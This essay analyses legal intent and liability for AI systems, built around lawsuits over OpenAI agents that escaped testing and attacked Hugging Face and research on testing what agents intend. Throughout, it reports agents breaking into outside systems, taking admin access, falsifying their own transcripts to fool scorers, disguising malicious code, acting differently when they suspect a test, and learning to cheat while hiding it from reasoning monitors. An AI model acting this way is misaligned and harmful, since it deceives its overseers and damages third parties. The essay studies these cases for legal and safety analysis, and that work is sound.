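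Soon after the attack, state officials demanded all material on any earlier unauthorized access by an OpenAI model (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 4 August 2026). They also asked about notes that a model had apparently left for future versions of itself, some explaining how agents could escape OpenAI's internal controls, and how the company responded. If employees had read such notes before July, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected an escape. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, has also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

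### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks orders under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conditions that unreasonably interfere with the safety or comfort of the community.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He argues that OpenAI protects the models it sells but removes those protections while training and testing new ones, even though it knows the new models behave unpredictably and can be deceptive and destructive. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew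 the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment.

He adds that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it was aware of them and may have been reckless, but if it missed them, it was at most negligent. Bonta can leave the question open for now, because a business can break the Unfair Competition Law without intending to, for example by making statements likely to deceive the public. The public nuisance claim may require him to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, as a California court required in a case against makers of lead paint, but not that it wanted or expected this particular attack.

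Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The other targets he names include the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Agents also obtained administrator access to important systems at OpenAI, including the one that stores its passwords.

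The number of incidents is good evidence that the problem was more than a single accident, which matters for an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before the July attack, because an incident the company found in August, when it searched its old records, may have gone unnoticed in June. Bonta will need the date of each incident and the date an employee first noticed it. He says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and has answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

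He also points to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring the policy called for. Such a policy can show that a company understood a risk and knew of a precaution, much as Tesla's manual did for the steering feature in Miami. It doesn't prove that anyone decided to omit the precaution, since the company may have been slow to adopt it.

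Bonta wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up its gains and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, or about $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack that way. An order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost it more than either sum.

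OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that the lawsuit seems to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The objection may be fair as a complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but it is a risky defence on foreseeability, because a developer that knows the problem is industry-wide cannot easily claim that the next escape was a surprise. OpenAI can answer that the other companies disclosed their cases only after the attack on Hugging Face.

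In November, four nonprofits brought a similar claim against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over the same kind of conduct. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Knowingly making a false report to the police is normally a crime. If no human knew about the tip, it raises the same problem as the hacking cases, because a prosecutor would have a false statement but no person who knew it was false.

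### Florida's investigation of ChatGPT

In the hacking cases, the agents acted on computers themselves, but Florida is investigating whether OpenAI is responsible for a crime that a person committed after talking to ChatGPT. The crime is the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and attempted murder.

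A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors had read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office relies on the state's accomplice rule, which makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty as the person who commits it.

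To be guilty under that rule, a person must both help and, according to Florida's standard jury instruction, have "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A shop assistant who sells ammunition is not an accomplice to a murder he knows nothing about, but he becomes one if the customer tells him the plan and he recommends a better cartridge because he wants it to succeed. Uthmeier's comparison therefore assumes the most important fact, that a person giving ChatGPT's answers would have wanted Ikner to kill people.

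OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters said ChatGPT gave factual answers that people could find in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). Public availability is not a complete defence, because an accomplice can help by giving directions that are printed on any map. The denial of encouragement matters more, and a jury could check it against the conversations.

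Even conversations that would persuade a jury of a human adviser's guilt would not be enough on their own to convict OpenAI, the possible defendant, because ChatGPT is not an employee whose crime makes the company guilty. Uthmeier's office seems to recognise this. It has demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, its organisation charts, and lists of the employees who worked on ChatGPT. Those documents could help identify someone who knew about Ikner's conversations before the shooting.

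Finding such a person would still not prove that OpenAI was an accomplice. A reviewer who saw an alarming conversation and failed to call the police may have behaved badly without wanting the shooting to happen. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about an Islamic State attack, the US Supreme Court similarly held that social media companies had not aided the attack merely by knowing that the group used their platforms and failing to do enough to remove it. The decision interpreted a federal terrorism statute and does not bind Florida's criminal courts, but it illustrates the difference between knowing that criminals use a service and aiding a particular crime.

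Manslaughter by culpable negligence might suit Florida's case better, because prosecutors would have to prove reckless disregard for human life but not a wish to help a killer. They would need evidence that people at OpenAI knew ChatGPT was likely to assist violent users and carried on regardless. They would also have to prove that its answers caused the deaths, even though Ikner himself decided to shoot.

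On 1 June 2026 Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive and unfair trade practices and for creating a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they knew ChatGPT was dangerous, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. On 28 September it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight while the case continues. Prosecutors have not announced criminal charges against the company.

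## Definitions of intent that can be tested on a machine

Florida's attorney general compared ChatGPT with a murderer without saying how to find out what a program was trying to achieve. English courts mostly leave the question of a human defendant's intent to common sense. In *R v Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge advised trial judges not to elaborate on what intent means and to rely on the jury's good sense. The trial judge in that case had told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look inside, so they had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

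Jurors can infer a defendant's intent because they assume that the defendant understands the world roughly as they do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) argues that this assumption fails for software. A test for programs therefore needs a definition that replaces words like "want" with things an investigator can check. Most AI agents choose between actions, many predict what those actions will lead to, and training gives them a measure for ranking the results, such as profit. A definition that mentions only choices, predictions and goals can apply to both a human trader and a trading program, and it leaves open whether the program feels anything.

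A testable definition of intent is most needed where an act is wrong because of its purpose. Honest traders cancel large orders, as spoofers do, so without a test of purpose a regulator cannot tell whether a trading program that learned its own strategy is spoofing, and its developer cannot check before releasing it.

### If the result were coming anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention with a thought experiment. Take the action that the agent chose and one of its results, and suppose that the result would have happened whatever the agent did. If some other action would then have been at least as good for the agent, it chose the original action in order to bring about that result. In symbols, an agent that chose action *a* intended to affect outcome *O* if, for some alternative *a′*:

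value of *a* ≤ value of *a′* with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it

"Value" means the agent's average payoff across the situations it considers possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

Suppose a trading agent earns 6 from an ordinary trade. It can first place a decoy order, which costs 1 and moves the price enough to earn the agent another 5. The decoy plan therefore earns 6 + 5 − 1 = 10, and the agent chooses it. The decoy also slows the exchange's processing of other people's orders, which doesn't affect the agent's profit.

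| What happens whatever the agent does | Ordinary trade | Decoy plan | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 6 | 10 | Decoy plan |
| The price moves | 11 | 10 | Ordinary trade |
| Order processing slows down | 6 | 10 | Decoy plan |

If the price were going to move anyway, the agent would not place the decoy, since that would save its cost, so it intended the price to move. It did not intend the slowdown, because it would place the decoy whether or not the slowdown would happen without it.

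The rule needs an addition for agents that act for more than one reason. Suppose the decoy also earns a rebate of 3, which makes the plan worth 13. Guaranteeing the price move raises the value of the ordinary trade to 11, and guaranteeing the rebate raises it to 9, so neither alone would make the agent give up the decoy. Guaranteeing both raises it to 14, which would. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a group of results that would change the agent's choice if all of them were guaranteed, but not if any of them were left out. The agent intended everything in that group, which here means both the price move and the rebate.

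Whether a result counts as intended can depend on which alternative the analyst compares the action with. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working. But if the alternative was another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intended only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way. In court, each side would propose the alternative that helped its case.

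Whether someone counts as intending a result can also depend on which results the analyst lists separately. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man whose body stops it before it reaches five other people. If the model lists the collision and the death separately, the person counts as intending the collision but not the death, because the collision alone stops the trolley. If the model lists them as one result, the person counts as intending the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the two should be listed as one if the person cannot imagine one without the other.

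The decoy moves the price because it deceives other traders. A trading firm's expert could leave that link out of the model and list the deception and the price move as two separate effects of the decoy. Under that model, the agent intended only the price move. If the model includes the link, guaranteeing the deception also produces the price move, and the agent intended both.

### Following the criminal law more closely

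Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition never counts side effects as intended, whereas English law treats a result as intended if the person knew it was virtually certain. Hal Ashton's proposed definitions for software follow the categories of criminal law.

| Kind of intent | What the agent must do | The trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Choose the action when it had an alternative, foresee that the action can cause the result, be able to observe or infer the result, and aim at it | Intends the price to move |
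| Oblique | Directly intend something else, while predicting that this result is almost certain to follow from the action or from its success | Intends the slowdown, if it predicted it |
| Ulterior | Foresee a situation in which it would intend the result, and already have a commitment to act that way if the situation arises | Intends to cancel the decoy later |

Under Ashton's test, which resembles the thought experiment above, an agent aims at a result if it would have chosen differently had its action been unable to produce that result. If the decoy could not move the price, the plan would be worth 5, so the agent would make the ordinary trade for 6.

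Several familiar rules carry over. Foresight depends on the agent's own predictions, not those of a reasonable person, and an agent can intend a result that it fails to achieve. It can also intend a result that it is unlikely to achieve, as an assassin does when shooting to kill from very far away. Any step that the agent must bring about to reach its goal counts as directly intended. If OpenAI's agents had to break into Hugging Face to learn how the company was scoring their test, they also intended the break-in.

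Ashton's definition of oblique intent is wider than knowledge under the Model Penal Code. Suppose a man puts a bomb on an airliner to collect insurance money, and the bomb has a one in ten chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are not practically certain, so he does not "know" of them in the Code's sense. But he obliquely intends them under Ashton's definition, because they are almost certain if his plan succeeds. The definition excludes results that the agent is trying to prevent. A robot surgeon that operates on a patient who would otherwise certainly die does not intend the death, even if the operation will almost certainly fail.

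Ulterior intent is the category that matters for the American spoofing statute, which applies when a trader places an order already intending to cancel it. If a program has stopped learning, an investigator can look for this intent by simulating what the program will do later. But Ashton's definition is too broad to identify spoofing by itself. It also covers an honest market-maker's program, which is committed to cancelling its offer if the market moves, because the definition does not require that situation to be likely. The decoy test can distinguish the two programs. A spoofing program would not place its large order if the price were going to move anyway, whereas the market-maker's program would drop its offer if the sale were going to happen anyway.

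### Testing behaviour when the goal is unknown

The calculations above need the agent's payoffs, which nobody may know for a trained program. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) replaces the calculation with an experiment. The investigator changes the situation so that the result will happen whatever the agent does, then watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the result was one of its reasons for acting. The paper proves that the experiment and the calculation give the same answer if the agent always finds the best course of action, however the investigator changes the situation, and takes extra trouble only when it gains by doing so.

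Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define the particular result an agent intends as the best result it considers possible. Under this definition, a video app that earns the most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running would intend that result, even though it cannot put anyone to sleep. A later definition corrects this flaw by requiring that an agent intend only results it believes it can cause.

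Ward and colleagues first apply their test to other researchers' results from a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and ran to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it. In ordinary levels, both programs would have appeared to be seeking the coin.

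They then tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help. In another conversation, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

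In one result that was harder to interpret, GPT-4 translated a French text with instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him, which seems unlikely. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

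A control could have the user name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name alone would be enough to cause the refusal, and the test would provide no evidence about teaching. A court should expect controls like this and many repetitions, because a small change in wording can alter a language model's answer. The GPT-4 conversations demonstrate the test but do not show how reliable it is.

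A more cautious procedure allows for an undecided result. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, describes an algorithm that scores a recorded episode for intention and agency. If the agency score is too low, or the intention score lies between a lower and an upper threshold, the algorithm reports insufficient evidence. It then generates similar scenarios, adds their results and tries again until it reaches a conclusion or a limit set by the user. This suits legal work, where "not proved" is a normal outcome. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and a threshold for intention is not a standard of proof, because a score of 0.95 does not mean that a jury can be 95% sure.

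### Habits without predictions

Some programs learn successful behaviour without learning to predict anything. Engineers call them "model-free" because they have no model of the world. The Q-learning sellers in the pricing experiments, for example, looked up each price in a table of scores and did not predict what a rival would do next. Such programs seem to act from habit rather than from a plan, which is a reason to doubt that they intend anything.

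Ashton and Franklin reply that people often act intentionally out of habit. Somebody who drives home from work without thinking about the route still means to get home. The law may excuse a sleepwalker, who is unaware of what he is doing, but it only reduces the guilt of a person who kills after losing his temper. Ashton and Franklin also borrow a test from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, under which a person intends an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. Many learning programs estimate their future rewards, so an investigator could check whether the estimate falls when an effect fails to appear. García Arenas used a similar idea when he applied the term "spoofing" only to cases in which the program did better if its large order went unfilled.

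This is a good answer to the claim that intent always requires deliberation, but the program still lacks foresight. The driver knows where the road goes and at some point decided to live there, whereas the program's table contains only scores. Ashton and Franklin accept that a model-free program cannot explain its actions, and that it is hard to get one to obey a rule such as "do not lie". They conclude that such programs may count as acting intentionally only when we consider them together with the environment that trained them.

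An investigator could not apply the test from Ward and colleagues directly to a finished table, because the table cannot respond to a guarantee that does not show up in the prices it reads. The investigator would have to retrain the program in a market where the result was already certain, then compare the two versions. The comparison would show which results the training had rewarded, which is useful evidence about the developer's choices, but it would not show what the program expected to happen.

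### Fifty sabotaged tasks and a hundred negotiations

The habit objection has less force against agents that write out a plan and revise it. Gervais and Nay, who argue that the law should treat intent by its function, tested AI agents for the kinds of behaviour from which courts infer a person's purpose. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a working web server that checked its users' identities. It faced repeated failures: software was missing, files were locked, another program was using the connection the server needed, and settings became corrupted halfway through. The order and severity of these failures varied at random across 50 trials.

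The agent never switched to a different goal. When a command failed, it usually tried something else and almost never repeated the same command. It completed the task most often when all four kinds of failure were present, apparently because small repairs were then hopeless and it had to start again in another way, such as in a different programming language. In several of the trials where it gave up, it had still written complete code that the sabotaged environment could not run. Gervais and Nay compare these trials to attempted crimes, in which an outside obstacle does not cancel the person's intent.

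In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, while the seller's had to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. They reached agreement every time, typically in less than half the rounds allowed, and added terms that nobody had suggested. They also bluffed without being told to, making extreme opening offers and citing budget ceilings and costs that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

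These observations are useful, but they are weak evidence of intent. Even with no change of goal in 50 trials, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 6%. The first experiment also lacks its most important comparison, a trial where a working server already exists. Stopping at that point would have shown that the agent's goal was a working server, while building a second one would have shown that it was following its instructions by rote. In the negotiations, the researchers could have told the buyer's agent that the seller had already accepted its price. If the agent kept claiming a tight budget, the claim would look like a habit picked up from human negotiators rather than a means of getting a discount.

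Each experiment used one kind of task, and no humans did the same tasks for comparison. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, created the experiments, ran them and made the first assessment of the results, with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as a further sign of how much such systems can do by themselves. It also makes the findings less reliable, because the same system could repeat one misunderstanding at every stage.

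From this and the case law they derive five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system chose its own methods, beyond what people had told it to do.
- **Persistence:** whether it kept pursuing the same goal when it met obstacles.
- **Reliance:** whether its design predictably leads people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
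- **Context:** whether it operates in a risky field or deals with vulnerable people, such as children.

The first two factors are about the system's behaviour, and the other three are about its effect on users, the difficulty of proof and the amount of harm it could do. These three are sensible reasons to make a company pay, but not evidence that the system was trying to do anything. If two identical trading agents placed the same decoy for the same reason, and one worked for a pension fund whose staff could not explain it, that agent would score higher on opacity and perhaps on context. Gervais and Nay accept that whether a system's conduct counts as intentional may vary between areas of law, so that it does in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution. The last three factors would be better left out when the question is only whether an agent acted deliberately.

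### Role-play, mistakes and blame

A language model told to play a burglar will look for a way into the house and stop looking once somebody hands its character the key. The model passes the test for intent, but one could say that only the character intended to get in. This distinction matters little if the model can take real actions, such as sending a payment, because the money leaves the bank account whichever character the model was playing.

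Role-play matters more when it affects what the model predicts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an old philosophical example, as do Ward and colleagues, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The Anthropic models that entered other organisations' computers had been told that they had no internet access, so they may have intended to break into those computers while predicting that the computers were part of the test. An investigator could rerun the episode, tell the models that the computers belong to strangers, and see whether they stop.

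Even a clear test result would not settle who deserves blame. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating off when the sun has warmed the room, so it arguably passes a simple version of the behavioural test. Ward and colleagues admit their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent. Gervais and Nay would hold people or companies responsible for an AI system's conduct without blaming the system. They compare AI systems to animals, which act purposefully but whose owners and keepers answer for them in law. They add that AI systems differ from animals because people design them and set their objectives.

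## Which kinds of proof carry over to advanced AI systems

When jurors have no formal definition of intent, they consider whether the defendant kept trying when something got in the way, what he stood to gain, whether he hid what he had done, and what he said about it. Investigators can look for the same things in an AI agent. They may also be able to read its internal state or rerun the event, which is impossible with a human defendant.

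| Evidence against a person | Counterpart for an AI agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence around obstacles | Trying other methods after a failure | Shows that the agent had a goal, but not always which one |
| Motive | What the agent expected to gain | Useful if the agent wrote down its reasons |
| Concealment | Altered logs, false labels, good behaviour only during tests | Depends on whom the agent was hiding from |
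| Similar past acts | What other copies of the model did | Good evidence of a tendency, but the copies share the same flaws |
| Statements | Reasoning traces and messages | Admissions are strong evidence, silence is weak |
| Brain scans and lie detectors | Readings of the model's internal activations | Promising, but too little tested to rely on alone |
| No equivalent | Reruns with one condition changed | Potentially the best evidence, if the developer has kept the model |

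Like the plus factors in price-fixing cases, these kinds of evidence usually have to work together.

### The records of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left an unusually full record. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes two main sources. One was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another on a message board they set up without permission. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning trace.

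The researchers estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Detectives investigating a human gang would rarely have most of its messages, let alone a written record of what nearly every member was thinking.

Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model ran the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied.

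OpenAI also chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says nothing important was removed without a note. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for future access are not really independent. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions. A court would want to know that before relying on the report, though it could also order OpenAI to produce the underlying records.

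### Persistence and motive

Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task without attacking the target, yet they carried on for days. They had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string improperly. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the strings they already had.

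The agents kept working after they had found the answers, which is hard to explain from their actions alone. Their persistence shows that they wanted something, but only their messages and reasoning show that they wanted to satisfy an examiner who did not exist. Their belief was the key fact, as Morissette's was when he took the bomb casings.

Persistence is also weaker evidence of intent in an agent than in a person. A burglar who comes back three nights in a row loses sleep and risks arrest, while an agent with budget left loses almost nothing by trying again. Developers also train agents not to give up, so an agent might persist just as long at a harmless task. The evidence is stronger when an agent gives something up, or weighs whether to, because that weighing is hard to dismiss as habit. Several agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments that might help the others,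 and one of them reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." Another agent had prepared a script to tell the group how the scorer worked, but deleted it after estimating that the script carried a risk of more than 10% to the agent's own task and deciding that the group would learn too little.

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had its AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts, who could give each agent several motives, found that 97 wanted the scorer's code, information about it or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. When the analysts chose a main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

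This changes the first account of the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, which supports METR's version. So does the behaviour of one agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating. It apparently hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest once other agents found no connection. Such a change would count as evidence under the behavioural test of intent, but this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and it may simply have run out of budget.

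The percentages are uncertain because METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and the two main motives overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt could also reveal how the scorer worked. All 100 agents joined in the same hour, when others were already attacking, so the agents that started the attack may have had different reasons. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

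METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced these motives. A prosecutor does not have to explain how a defendant came to have a motive, but a developer needs that explanation for a model because it has to predict what the next one will do.

### Hiding from whom?

Lying and destroying evidence can show that a person knew they were doing wrong. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts were clearly interested in tampering with their own records, and about 7% did so in parts of their transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests. More skilful tampering would be harder to spot, so METR could not rule it out.

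When agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, the reason was always to fool the automated scorer, never a person. They rarely thought about hiding from people. A court could conclude from this that they knew they were breaking the rules of the test, but it would need other evidence to conclude that they knew they were harming strangers.

Other evidence fills part of that gap. One agent gave the harmless title "Draft: CI diagnostics" to a malicious submission to Hugging Face. Another wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." When an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, one that had played a leading part in the attack vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The agent that objected evidently recognised some limits, so it is difficult to argue that such agents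 had no idea what was permitted.

Out of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. An agent's silence is weaker evidence of guilt than a person's silence about a crime he has joined, because some agents thought they had no way to report anything and others thought reporting was not part of their task.

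### Models that recognise a test

Test results can be poor evidence of how an AI model behaves in real use if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as the more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges.

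Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from its user. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that recognising a test caused models to take fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when there are no signs of a test.

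The same question has arisen over Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code during a British government test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

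METR reviewed part of that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Its criticism makes it more persuasive, because Anthropic had little reason to allow criticism it could show to be wrong.

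If a set of tests would catch a badly behaved model only half the time, passing them merely halves the odds that the model is badly behaved. A defendant could fairly use clean test results to show that it had looked for problems, but they would be weak evidence that a particular agent had acted innocently.

An agent that wrongly thinks it is in a test may behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The Anthropic models that broke into real organisations' systems had been told that they were in a simulation, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

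### One model, many copies

American courts do not let a prosecutor argue that a defendant probably committed a burglary because he has committed others. Jurors might convict him for his reputation, even though people change. Federal Rule of Evidence 404(b) does allow evidence of past acts for other purposes, such as proving intent or showing that something was not an accident.

Repeated runs of a model provide a much better comparison than a person's past conduct, because a developer can run identical copies with the same instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of the British test. That is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between 11% and 35%. This is far too often to be a freak accident.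 But the model did not behave this way in most runs, so the rate cannot establish what happened in a run whose record is missing.

Matching choices by copies of an AI system are weaker evidence than matching choices by people who decided separately, because the copies may share a single misunderstanding. The Hugging Face agents all got their mistaken idea of the scorer from the same paper. They also influenced each other. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. One wrote that the attack was out of scope but that there were "peers doing it".

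Developers can search for similar acts across far more records than a human investigator could. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three incidents it disclosed in July. It later found a fourth in transcripts that search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Because a search can miss incidents, courts need to know how thorough it was before relying on a developer's claim that it found no similar cases.

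### What reasoning traces leave out

A model writes its reasoning trace while working, before any accusation, so the trace is closer to a record made at the time than to a confession. A court would need to know how often the trace includes the factors that actually drove the model's decision.

Lee and Park's 2026 pricing experiments, described earlier, showed that a trace can be wrong about this. The clearest measurements come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or stray data that appeared to come from the answer key. If a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the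 time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could get a high score by taking a shortcut instead of solving the problem. It learned to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the shortcut in less than 2% of cases. Instead, it often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

These experiments made it easy for the model to use the hint without writing anything down. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, planted no hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and checked whether the models argued for the same answer both times. The rate of this unfaithful reasoning was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.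 The contrast with the 25% figure shows how much the result depends on the test.

Written reasoning also tends to reveal more when the task is difficult. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR repeated the hint experiments with clues that needed real calculation. When the models could not use a clue without working it out in writing, they almost always showed the work. This helps investigators of complicated events, because an agent can follow a hint silently but would find it much harder to plan a three-day operation with hundreds of others and leave no trace of the plan.

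Reasoning traces have already helped catch AI models cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

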